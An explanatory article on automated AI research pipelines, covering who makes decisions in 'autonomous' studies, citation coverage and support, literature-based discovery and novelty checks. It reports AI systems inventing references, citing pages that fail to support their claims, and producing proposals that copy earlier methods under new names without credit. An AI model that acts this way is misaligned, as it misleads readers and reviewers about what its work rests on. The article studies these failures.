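# Automated research pipelines and what their papers show about original contribution

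## What an automated research pipeline does

An automated research pipeline is an AI system that carries out a study and writes the paper. Given a topic, it searches earlier work, proposes questions, writes and runs the code for an experiment, and drafts a paper with figures and references. The series of steps is either fixed or managed by the system itself. Most pipelines are used in machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, because experiments there run entirely on a computer. A few are used in biology, physics or mathematics.

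Language models make this possible. Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word (or piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on very large amounts of text enables it to answer questions, follow instructions and write working programs. On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as search, code and files. Software carries out each command the model writes and returns the result as text. If a program crashes, for example, the model receives the error message and writes a corrected version. In a pipeline, one or more agents work in steps, and the output of each step, such as a plan or a table of results, becomes the input of the next.

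### One study, from idea to review

A well-documented example is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the system's work into four phases: ideas, experiments, write-up and review. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes one of the system's studies in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

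The researchers first gave the system the theme of a workshop, a small specialist meeting attached to a conference, on negative and unexpected results in deep learning. The system generated about forty ideas, each with a hypothesis and a list of experiments, and searched a database of papers to avoid repeating existing work. One idea concerned compositional generalization, the ability of a neural network to handle new combinations of parts it already knows. For example, a network that has learned to evaluate 3 + 4 and 2 × 5 should also be able to evaluate 3 + 2 × 5. The hypothesis was that a network would generalize better if its training included an extra penalty for sharp changes in its internal representation from one symbol to the next.

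The system wrote its own experiment code and trained networks on short, synthetic arithmetic expressions. The hypothesis failed, as the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes interfered with training. Performance fell as the expressions grew more complex, with or without the penalty. The original plan also included tests on machine translation and semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formal query), but the finished study used only the arithmetic expressions.

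The system wrote the paper from its saved notes and plots. It filled in a blank conference template section by section, searched Semantic Scholar for papers to cite, and kept the draft within the workshop's four-page limit. A model that can read images commented on the figures. The paper presents the failure as its finding, suggesting that a penalty of this kind may not be enough to produce compositional structure and may conflict with the main training objective. No person edited the code, results, figures or text.

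In the last phase, the manuscript goes to an AI reviewer, a language model set up to score papers as a conference referee would. The AI Scientist's reviewer writes five separate reviews, with scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, then combines them into a decision to accept or reject. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* that a critic working from the text can notice that a claim looks unsupported, but cannot establish whether the experiment behind it ran correctly without examining the data and code. The researchers also sent this paper and two others to the workshop, where human referees scored this one above the acceptance threshold.

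### From the first preprint to the present

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. In the 1980s, programs such as BACON recovered physical laws from tables of data. In the 2000s, a "robot scientist" called Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genetics and ran experiments to test them. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, observe that Adam produced knowledge no person had supplied, but that people had engineered its model of the organism, its laboratory tests and its range of possible hypotheses in advance.

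Language models loosened that last constraint, since a system that writes its own code can vary an experiment in ways its builders did not list. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint posted in August 2024 before peer review, presented a first version that produced papers for less than $15 each. It still needed a human-written template, a short program that ran a small experiment, such as training a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare, which the system then modified. Its builders described the output as hundreds of "medium-quality papers" in a week. The second version, from April 2025, needed no template and produced the workshop submissions. The *Nature* article of 26 March 2026 covers both versions and reports that the papers score higher when newer language models run the pipeline. The scores come from the system's own AI reviewer, so the trend is evidence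 of both what that reviewer scores highly and the quality of the research.

Many other systems have appeared since. Kosmos, which analyzes scientific datasets, reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code in a twelve-hour run. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, cite a system called FARS that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Beneventano's survey gives FARS less weight as evidence because little technical documentation is public. Some pipelines are expensive to run. ScientistTwo, a Google pipeline that tries to improve on the methods of published papers, costs about $3,800 per problem on average, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

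Builders disagree about how much structure a pipeline needs. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent months writing tools to direct their agents and concluded that the tools mostly got in the way. They replaced them with a statement of scope, a folder of papers, access to computing and an instruction to keep working, and had results within a day. Ha (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Agentic Scientist*, the successor to Sakana AI's earlier system. Experiments that removed parts of that system suggest that reliable autonomy depends on the layer coordinating the agents as well as the underlying model. One finding comes from mostly theoretical work and the other from computational experiments, and the first rests on one team's experience. Both systems count as pipelines here because both carry a study through to a paper.

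### Three decisions that people often keep

Descriptions such as "fully automated" usually refer to what happens within a single run. Outside the run, people often set the research area, choose the question, or choose which outputs to show, and a finished paper rarely makes clear which of these decisions they made.

In the workshop study, people were involved in all three. They supplied the theme, and after the first twenty or so ideas they changed the instructions to favor applied fields such as agriculture and public health, which produced about twenty more. They picked three ideas from the combined pool, ran the pipeline several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. The team argues that this selection did not change the papers, because without it the pipeline would have produced the same papers among many others, at greater total cost. That is a fair answer to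 who wrote the text. But a manuscript picked from several runs reflects both the system's best work and the judgment of the people who picked it, so the question of what the papers show about the system remains open. The team openly said that it aimed to find out whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed peer review, not how often it would.

Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) designed Agent Laboratory to carry out other people's ideas. A user supplies a research idea and some notes, and agents with roles such as "PhD student" and "ML engineer" review the literature, run the experiments and write the report. The system has an autonomous mode, which runs without intervention, and a co-pilot mode, in which a person can guide the work (*AgentRxiv*, 2025). Even the autonomous mode starts from the user's idea, so "autonomous" covers less of the research here than it does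 for The AI Scientist.

Google's AI co-scientist produces hypotheses and experimental protocols but leaves the study itself to others. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A scientist states a goal and can add constraints or initial ideas, then agents generate hypotheses and rank them in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Experts took part in all three laboratory validations. In one, researchers asked the system how a certain family of mobile DNA elements comes to exist across different species of bacteria, a question they already knew was worth asking. Their group had found the answer but had not published it, and the system proposed the same mechanism.

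| System | Research area | Question | Outputs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (workshop study) | People | The system proposed about forty ideas; people picked three | People, who chose the best run for each idea |
| AI co-scientist | People | People set the goal; the system proposes and ranks hypotheses within it | The system ranks; experts decide what to test |
| Agent Laboratory | People | People | People decide whether to accept the report |

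*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey that grades systems from L0 (human only) to L4 (fully autonomous), puts all three at L2, where AI executes the work and people verify it. That grade is reasonable for verification, but it doesn't reflect the differences in the question column, which matter most for deciding whose idea a paper contains. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that some systems start from a code template and others from a question or a dataset, so comparing their overall scores means little without knowing what each system started with.

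People can also give up more of these decisions than any row of the table shows. Gusev and Bernal Neira set only the scope, which could be a whole field, and left every question to the agents. They then released all the agents' output as it stood on 25 September 2026, without selecting or editing it. As a result, nobody has yet reviewed all of it, but the two found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

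The division of work between human and system can change from one run to the next. Ha describes a system that can work either as a tool for a human researcher or on its own. A conference on artificial life accepted a paper in 2026 that was made using the system as a tool, so the acceptance is not evidence of what the system does alone. A claim about machine originality therefore needs a provenance record for the paper in dispute, showing who or what chose the area, the question, the method and the outputs shown.

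### Four properties, and how a paper can be evidence for them

Even if such a record shows that a machine made every choice, it would not settle what the work is worth. Four terms help distinguish the possible answers.

- **Novelty** is the property of not having been done or said before in the field.
- **Significance** is how much a result, if true, changes what a field believes or can do.
- A **frontier contribution** is a true, new and significant addition to what a field knows or can do.
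- **Insight** is the grasp, by whoever did the work, of why a question matters or why an answer holds.

These properties have to be checked in different ways. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe finding out whether a result has appeared before as a matter of searching, reading and comparing. The result's importance is a matter of judgment, and experts often disagree about it. A frontier contribution also has to be true, which depends on the data, code or proof behind the paper. Insight belongs to the researcher, human or machine, rather than to the result. *AutoResearch AI* does not list it separately among the five criteria it proposes for judging automated research, which are novelty, validity, impact, reliability and provenance.

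The study of arithmetic expressions shows how a paper can have some of these properties without the others. Its negative result could be new but matter little. The result could also be correct even if nothing in the process understood why the penalty should have worked or why it failed. All the workshop's referees asked for a clearer justification of the penalty. Its absence is some evidence against insight but doesn't rule it out, since human authors also leave out their reasons.

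"Counts somewhat against" can be made precise. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The ratio tells a reader how far to move from an earlier opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose that, before looking outside, someone puts the odds of rain at 1 to 4, a probability of one in five. A neighbor walks in carrying an umbrella. If the neighbor carries one on 90% of rainy days and 45% of dry days, the likelihood ratio is 90/45, or 2. This doubles the odds of rain to 2 to 4, a probability of one in three. Although the neighbor almost always carries an umbrella when it rains, the umbrella is weak evidence of rain because the neighbor often carries one on dry days too.

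Fluency and good referencing are evidence that a paper is important only to the extent that they are less common among unimportant papers, even though nearly all important papers may have them. The selection of outputs also matters. If a good pipeline produces a convincing paper in half of its runs and a poor pipeline does so in a tenth, a convincing paper from a single run is five times as likely with the good pipeline as with the poor one. If people ran each pipeline ten times and showed only the best result, the good pipeline would almost certainly have a convincing paper to show, but the poor one would too about 65% of the time, assuming that the runs are independent. The ratio would then drop to about 1.5 for the same paper.

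Most readers see only the paper, not the discarded runs, the code or the record of who chose what. Which of the four properties (novelty, significance, frontier contribution and insight) can they judge from the paper alone?

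## Literature surveys and citation coverage

A reader who has only the paper can still check its references, since it takes just a few minutes to look up a cited work and compare it with the sentence that cites it. Kong and colleagues count literature review among the fastest-maturing parts of automated research, partly because outsiders can check so much of it. A good reference list is some evidence of novelty, since a pipeline that has found the relevant work is less likely to repeat it. The strength of that evidence depends on how the pipeline searched and what counts as a good list.

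### From a topic to a reference list

To start a survey, a language model turns the topic into search terms, and software sends them to a database of papers such as Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex. *Medea*, an agent for drug discovery, queries both at once, merges the results and removes duplicates by comparing titles and identifiers. Some searches match keywords, while others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many systems also follow citations from the first results to other papers, because a relevant paper may contain none of the search terms.

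The next step is screening. In Medea, a language model scores each paper for relevance and type of study. A system then extracts claims from the remaining papers, groups them by subject and drafts the text. Without the grouping, a survey tends to become a list of summaries. The system in *DeepSurvey* (2026) clusters the papers, compares them with each other and attaches citations to points in the outline before it writes the sentences that use them. The last step is verification, which involves finding the reference in a database and reading the source to see whether it supports the sentence. The pipeline in *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) does both.

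The AI Scientist does much of this in the opposite order, writing up its experiments before it looks for papers to cite. It queries Semantic Scholar for up to 20 rounds and compares the results with the manuscript. For each paper it might cite, it writes a short justification that guides how the text uses the reference. A separate search before the experiments, of up to ten rounds in the first version, checks whether the idea resembles existing work. Long (2026) objects in *AI-Supervisor* that novelty searches like this one filter ideas but never map the field. The citation loop doesn't map it either, since it looks for papers that fit a manuscript whose argument is already settled. Lu and colleagues list inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

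Other pipelines read the literature first. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes one that starts from a few seed papers, follows their citations, and reads up to 100 papers in full on each topic. By design, it can cite only papers it has retrieved and read. Agent Laboratory reads much less. According to Long, it retrieves the top 20 abstracts for each query and fails most often in this phase.

Some systems only read and synthesize papers. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, describe PaperQA2, built at the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. It splits the papers it finds into passages and ranks them by embedding. A language model then summarizes each of the top 30 or so as it relates to the user's question and scores its relevance. The answer draws on only the best few summaries. If these seem inadequate, the agent can search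 again or follow citations. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers removed the summarizing step, and the system found the right paper less often when it couldn't follow citations.

PaperQA2 was tested on 248 multiple-choice questions about details in the body of recent biology papers, with each answer meant to appear in only one paper. It answered 66% of all the questions correctly, and 85% of those it chose to answer. Biologists who had a doctorate or were working toward one got 68% of all the questions right, and 74% of those they chose to answer, with about a week, full internet access and a cash incentive. PaperQA2's successor, PaperQA3, also reads figures and tables, and draws on more than 150 million papers and patents. White, Braza and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing PaperQA3*, report a gain in accuracy of 15% to 45%. OpenScholar, a comparable open system, searches 45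 million open-access papers, according to *Now in Nature* (2026), an announcement from Ai2, the research institute that helped build it.

### Four measures of a reference list

Suppose 80 relevant papers exist on a question, and a paper written by an automated pipeline cites 60 works. Of those 60, 54 are among the relevant papers, four are real papers on other subjects, and two do not exist. The paper has 120 sentences with a citation, and the cited source supports 90 of them.

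| Measure | What it asks | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage (recall) | How much of the relevant work does the paper cite? | 54 of 80, or 67.5% |
| Precision | How many of the cited works are relevant? | 54 of 60, or 90% |
| Existence | How many of the cited works are real? | 58 of 60, or about 97% |
| Support | How many citing sentences does the source back up? | 90 of 120, or 75% |

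A paper can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, citing only the three most famous papers would give perfect precision but coverage below 4%. Studies also use terms differently. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses "citation recall" for whether sentences that need a citation have one, which doesn't show what a survey missed.

The paper in the example missed 26 relevant works. Suppose one of them already answers the question, but in the vocabulary of another field. Geostatisticians, for example, use the name "kriging" for what machine-learning researchers call Gaussian process regression, so a search for one term can miss decades of work under the other. Because coverage gives every missed paper the same weight, citing this one would raise coverage only from 67.5% to 68.75%, even though the paper would show that the main result is not new.

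To find related work in other fields, Long's system traces a method's failure through successive causes to a general mechanism, then searches for that mechanism using each field's own terms. Long evaluates the system through case studies, which cannot show how often such a search would find the key paper.

### How much of the field a search finds

Nobody knows the true number of relevant papers, so most tests measure coverage against the reference list of a published human-written paper. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) did this for 250 computer science papers from June 2025. Keyword search alone found less than 20% of the references, no matter how many results they allowed. Following citations from the initial results raised this to more than 80%.

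The higher figure requires a list of 10,000 candidates, from which a pipeline that cites 60 papers would still have to choose. The best method's top 1,000 results contained only 52% of the references, and its top 100 only 22%. The search also had the advantage of starting from the full text of the finished paper, while a pipeline at the start of a study has only a topic or an idea.

Human reference lists are an imperfect standard too. Sahu and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant each cited paper was to the paper citing it. It rated 51% of the human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the best automated lists of the same length. People were also about 2.5 times as likely to cite themselves or a direct co-author. Some of the difference in relevance comes from the method, because the model rated each cited paper from its title and abstract alone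 and would tend to give low scores to papers properly cited for software or a standard technique. But a pipeline scored against a human list can still lose points for leaving out a paper that a human author cited out of habit or courtesy.

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compares a human expert's literature search with those of three AI systems from mid-2025. It pools the results and sorts them into papers that both found, papers that only the human found, relevant papers that only the AI found, and irrelevant papers from the AI. This is fairer than testing the AI against the human's list, which would count a relevant paper that the expert missed as an error. The pool still leaves out any paper that both missed, such as a relevant one that uses another field's vocabulary.

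### Invented references and unsupported sentences

A language model that writes references from memory may produce plausible references to works that don't exist. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a test of 13 models in which the share of invented references ranged from 14% to 95%. Systems invent fewer references when they take them from an index. An audit in *ScientistOne* found rates of up to 21% among research systems that did not tie their references to retrieved papers. In the physics comparison, ChatGPT Deep Research, which searches the web, invented none, and 78% of its references were correct in every detail.

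Automated surveys can cite real papers that are irrelevant to their topic. *BizSage* (2026) checked every citation in 20 surveys per system against Crossref, a registry of publications, and people reviewed the entries that had no match. The paper's own system had no invented references among 894, and two rival research agents had five and two. However, about 40% of the real references from one rival, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields, which a check for existence would not detect.

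Invented references also appear in papers that people submit under their own names. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found at least one invented reference in nearly 300 of them, most from 2025. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that the scan found 100 invented references in 53 papers, each of which had passed three to five referees. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 146,000 invented references in the preprints and journal articles of 2025. These counts reflect how people use AI in writing, so they are not error rates for pipelines.

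Automatic checks produce many false alarms. A reference may fail to match because its link is dead or because software garbled it while extracting it from a PDF, and *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) separates both cases from references that resemble no known work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a manual check of 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers, which confirmed only 30 as invented, in 14 papers. The standard for confirmation was conservative, so the true number may be higher. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, the confirmed count rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

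Cited pages are much more likely to exist than to support the claims they are cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 research questions. Software paired each sentence with its citation and retrieved the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the sentences, depending on the model.

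When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, citation support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, in which a model with more sources to combine is more likely to mix them up. That is plausible, but longer reports with more specific claims could produce the same drop.

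The absolute numbers are somewhat uncertain. The team, from the consultancy PwC, calibrated its AI judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts, and the judge failed a sentence whenever it was uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, so some failures may involve sentences the citation was not meant to support. The test used general web questions, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. But these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap between relevance and support, or the decline with more searching.

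People make unsupported claims as well. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 write articles on 240 human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Experts graded 375 statements without knowing which article each came from. The cited source failed to support 13.5% of PaperQA2's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. That is a good result for a system from 2024, though Wikipedia is a lower standard than a review article by specialists.

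### Combining several papers

Tests that require finding a fact in the literature are now fairly easy for the best models. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the multiple-choice biology questions with 168 that require a written answer. *BioMedArena* (2026) reports that six recent models, without the tools it adds, averaged between 75% and 93% on these questions and similar ones about patents and clinical trials. But each question depends on one document, so a model can do well without comparing papers.

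Comparing papers is harder for these systems. Kong and colleagues conclude that they still struggle to reason about how several papers relate, and cite a benchmark on which accuracy at finding papers by their relations to one another is often low. In the most detailed test of this kind, Skarlinski and colleagues used their system to search for contradictions. It extracted 3,180 claims from 93 randomly chosen biology papers and compared each with the rest of the literature. It found an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper, and experts who read its evidence and reasoning agreed with it in 70% of the cases they checked.

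The researchers worried that the system's reasoning had swayed these experts, so they ran a second test. Experts saw the same passages as the system, but not its reasoning, and judged whether each claim was contradicted. They agreed with each other on about 76% of claims and with the system on only 60%. The second test mixed contradicted and uncontradicted claims, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 70%. The results suggest that the system judged claims differently from specialists, and the researchers suspect the system was overconfident.

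### What high coverage shows

High coverage shows that the pipeline found the published literature in its field, so its paper is less likely to repeat well-known work unknowingly. Kong and colleagues point out that when a survey misses a competing method, the omission carries over unnoticed into the ideas, the writing and even the replies to reviewers, so a thorough survey protects every later step.

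High citation coverage is weak evidence that a paper contributes anything. If 90% of important papers have high coverage, and so do 80% of unimportant papers from pipelines that search well, then high coverage multiplies the odds that a paper is important by only 90/80, or about 1.1. Low coverage multiplies them by 10/20, which halves them. As search tools improve, more unimportant papers will have long and accurate reference lists, and high coverage will be even weaker evidence.

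Citation coverage doesn't measure which papers matter, or what they matter for. White and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. Many researchers believed that one geometric component was the key to its success, and much work on similar designs followed. A figure in the original paper shows that removing the component had only a modest effect in most settings, although the text doesn't mention this. A survey that cites the paper gets the same credit for coverage whether it repeats the common belief or corrects it. A relevant study can also be poor evidence. *LABBench2* includes 150 questions, drawn from systematic reviews in medicine, about why experts excluded a particular study. A survey that cited the excluded studies as good evidence could have excellent coverage and still reach the wrong conclusion.

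Citation coverage also doesn't measure whether a survey reports conflicts between papers. Skarlinski and colleagues describe a 2010 study that linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in colorectal cancer to longer survival, and a study a year later that linked them to shorter survival. A survey could cite both in one sentence as work on LEF1 and cancer, and so have complete coverage, without telling the reader that they disagree.

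Finally, a survey can find only what has been written down and indexed. Laurent and colleagues describe the main text of most papers as a "curated and incomplete" account of the study. Some of the rest is in supplementary files, tables and databases. In *BioMedArena*, the same six models scored 10% to 25% on questions about such material, and 50% to 65% with better retrieval tools. But better tools cannot retrieve the unpublished knowledge that practitioners often need to judge whether a question is worth asking, such as which dataset has unreliable labels or which well-known method nobody in the laboratory could get to work.

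A serious counterargument is that reading widely enough can itself produce insights. *Automating the practice of science* argues that a person may be able to integrate only a few hundred articles into a review, chosen according to that person's expertise and biases, while language models may manage thousands or even millions, in many languages. Specialists rarely read far outside their field, so the two halves of a connection between fields may be in print without anyone having read both. The search for contradictions is a modest example, since no person could compare thousands of claims with the whole literature. On this view, a machine should be better than a person at finding the answer when it is written in another field's vocabulary.

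The reply is right about what broad reading makes possible, but the results on support are a reason for caution. Onweller and colleagues tested two models with different search limits, and both reported the content of their sources less reliably as the limit rose. A connection between two papers is worthless if the system has misread either of them. When a pipeline does find a real connection, the evidence is a claim that follows from two bodies of work together but that neither contains alone. A reader can check that claim directly, however many references the paper has. Literature-based discovery, one of several ways in which pipelines search for gaps, aims to find such claims.

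## Finding gaps in the literature

Literature-based discovery began in 1986, when Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He ran no experiment. He got the idea from two sets of medical articles that nobody had read together.

### The fish oil case

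The method involves three concepts, A, B and C. Some articles link A to B and others link B to C, but none links A to C. That A and C are linked is then a hypothesis to test. In this case A was fish oil, B was a set of changes in the blood, and C was Raynaud's syndrome.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes Swanson's search. He first found a few reports that people with Raynaud's have unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for articles on such blood changes, excluding any with Raynaud's in the title, and found evidence that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* notes that he went through the titles by hand. Swanson called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*,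 describes several more of his finds, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

Published links between fish oil and thinner blood, and between thick blood and Raynaud's, don't prove that fish oil helps Raynaud's patients. Fish oil might thin the blood too little to help, or thick blood might be a result of Raynaud's rather than a cause. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited a clinical trial at Albany Medical College as support for the hypothesis. The full results are in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). In the trial, 32 patients took capsules of fish oil or olive oil, and researchers timed how long their fingers withstood cold before blood flow stopped. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 46 minutes after six weeks. The benefit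 appeared only in primary Raynaud's, the form without an underlying disease. The trial was small and its main results were only just statistically significant, but it tested a prediction that nobody had made before Swanson.

Few researchers followed it up. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on both subjects 15 years later and found only five. Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial, and one reported no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease.

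Wren also shows how many other hypotheses the same method produces. Software recorded which of about 113,000 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms appeared together in 12.9 million medical records. Some terms appear alongside almost everything, so nearly any starting term has an indirect link to most of the others. When Wren ranked the terms linked to Raynaud's by how many intermediate terms they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th. A measure designed to favor specific links over vague ones ranked it even lower, at 1,512th. Arrowsmith, the program that Swanson later built with Neil Smalheiser, therefore relied on filters, such as ignoring a list of several thousand words and restricting results to categories like dietary factors. A person still had to decide which of the remaining links made medical sense.

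### Three meanings of "gap"

Researchers use the word "gap" for at least three things:

- **A combination nobody has published.** No paper connects these two subjects, or applies this method to this problem.
- **A question nobody has answered.** The answer isn't in print, and nobody can work it out from what is already known.
- **A question whose answer would matter.** At least one possible answer would change what a field believes or can do.

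Even if no one has published on a particular combination of topics, the answer may already be known. For example, there is probably no published trial of whether vitamin C prevents scurvy in accountants, but it is known to do so because a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and accountants need the vitamin as much as anyone else.

An unpublished combination may also raise an open question that isn't worth answering. For example, probably nobody knows whether abstracts about Raynaud's contain more commas than abstracts about migraine. Someone could find out in an afternoon, but the answer wouldn't change what any doctor, patient or researcher does.

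The question of whether fish oil helps people with Raynaud's was a gap in all three senses in 1986. No one had published on the combination, the two literatures together suggested an answer but could not establish it, and a positive answer would give patients a treatment. A literature search can show only that a combination is unpublished, and only within the literature searched. The other two kinds of gap depend on what existing knowledge implies and what people would do with the answer.

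### How pipelines look for gaps

Many pipelines start with limitations that researchers have stated. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and Bada, 2025) distinguishes explicit gaps, which a paper declares, from implicit gaps, which a reader has to infer from context. It reports that language models could identify both kinds in biomedical papers, and larger models often did better. The system that Long describes also collects the weaknesses that referees point out in public reviews. A stated limitation is some evidence that a specialist considers the question open, but authors also list limitations out of convention, and later work may have dealt with them.

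Other systems look for contradictions, as Skarlinski and colleagues did with claims from biology papers. If two studies measured the same thing and got conflicting results, the question is still open. Long's system downloads the code for five leading methods, runs each on the tests its authors used, and flags any that fail to reproduce the published numbers. Long argues that earlier systems inferred gaps from text alone and never checked where existing methods fail. A failed reproduction is better evidence of a problem than a sentence in a limitations section, if the agent has set up the code correctly.

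A third approach, the closest to Swanson's, combines methods with problems. Long describes a system called ResearchAgent that counts how often about 50,000 terms appear together and uses the counts to suggest connections between fields, such as between the gene-editing tool CRISPR and a standard collection of fruit-fly strains. Another system, SciAgents, takes random paths through a network of concepts from materials science. Methods like these can generate unpublished combinations almost without limit, so they have the same problem as Wren's list.

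Finally, a pipeline can start from a new technology and look for people with a question they could not answer without it. The advantage is that this explains why the question is still open. If a study needs data that first became available last year, the lack of earlier studies doesn't suggest that the question is uninteresting.

### The novelty check and its two errors

Most pipelines then check the candidates for novelty, whichever method produced them. In a typical example, the pipeline in *NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) queries databases with each of its hypotheses and drops those that overlap with earlier work.

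The check is a similarity search. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, describe one in detail. A language model turns the idea into search terms and possible titles, and software also searches for passages that resemble the whole idea. Embeddings narrow the results to the 100 most similar papers. A language model then picks the ten that come closest in purpose, method, evaluation and field of application, and another call to a model compares the idea with those ten. In simplified form, the rule is:

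idea is "novel" if its similarity to the closest retrieved paper is below a threshold

Some systems calculate a score instead. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, weights similarity to retrieved papers at 70% and a language model's estimate of novelty at 30%.

Shahid and colleagues define an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, method or evaluation, combines them in a new way, or applies them in a new field. An unpublished combination can meet this definition even if the question is already settled or not worth answering. The vitamin C trial in accountants, for example, could count as a new application.

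The check can also mistake an old idea in new words for a new one, because the search misses the original or the comparison fails to recognize it. Shahid and colleagues tested their checker on 58 ideas that were not new, including 45 taken from published papers. It recognized only 5% of them as old with keyword search alone, but 90% with the full search. Because every idea in the test was old, the result does not show how often the full system would wrongly reject new ones. Shahid and colleagues also cite an outside evaluation of The AI Scientist, whose check had passed as new micro-batching, a well-established technique for training a network on small portions of data at a time.

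The opposite error is to reject a new idea because its words are familiar. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on submissions to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. An idea counted as novel if the paper was accepted with scores in the top tenth of its area, most referees praised its originality and none disputed it. In one case, a model called an idea novel because it combined two concepts, as the referees had. When given papers that presented each concept separately, the same model dismissed the idea as a "direct combination of existing ingredients".

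Retrieved papers can also lead a model to accept an old idea as new. One model correctly classified a machine-generated idea as a broad mix of known components. When given five retrieved abstracts, none of which covered the whole idea, it classified the idea as novel. These examples come from ten cases that Sternlicht and colleagues chose because retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so they illustrate how the errors arise but can't be used to estimate how often. Even with unlimited web search, a newer model did no better than older models given five abstracts.

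The verdicts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sternlicht and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of ideas, one from a highly rated paper and one generated by a language model. They asked which idea referees had judged novel in one version of the instructions, and simply which idea was novel in the other. The model's verdict changed on 56% of the pairs. The accuracy figures in this part of the study rest on the assumption that the generated ideas were less novel, which one expert checked on 30 pairs. The inconsistency is a problem even without that assumption, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

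### Experts look for copied ideas

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested what gets past such checks. They asked 13 experts in language processing to examine 50 research documents written by language models, telling them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Experts in earlier studies had rated such documents for novelty. Ten of the documents were papers that the builders of The AI Scientist had chosen as examples. Four were published examples from a proposal generator by Chenglei Si and colleagues, and Gupta and Pruthi used the same generator to write the other 36.

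They scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the suspected sources' authors and adjusted the scores based on their replies. Afterwards, 12 of the 50 documents (24%) scored 4 or 5. Including cases in which the authors could not be reached raises the count to 18 (36%). The 12 confirmed cases included three of The AI Scientist's ten showcased papers and two of the four examples from Si and colleagues.

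One of those examples proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Each step matched a step in a 2023 paper under a different name. For instance, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper confirmed the match. Experts who had previously rated the proposal for novelty had missed the match, which suggests that even specialists may not recognize an old method in new terms unless they are looking for one.

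To test automatic plagiarism checks, Gupta and Pruthi had a language model write proposals that were disguised versions of 480 published papers. When a model received both a proposal and its source, it recognized the copying about 89% of the time. When it had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, it succeeded 51% or 69% of the time, depending on the model, so most of the difficulty was in finding the right paper. The plagiarism service Turnitin and the literature system OpenScholar, each tested on 36 of the proposals, detected none of the copying.

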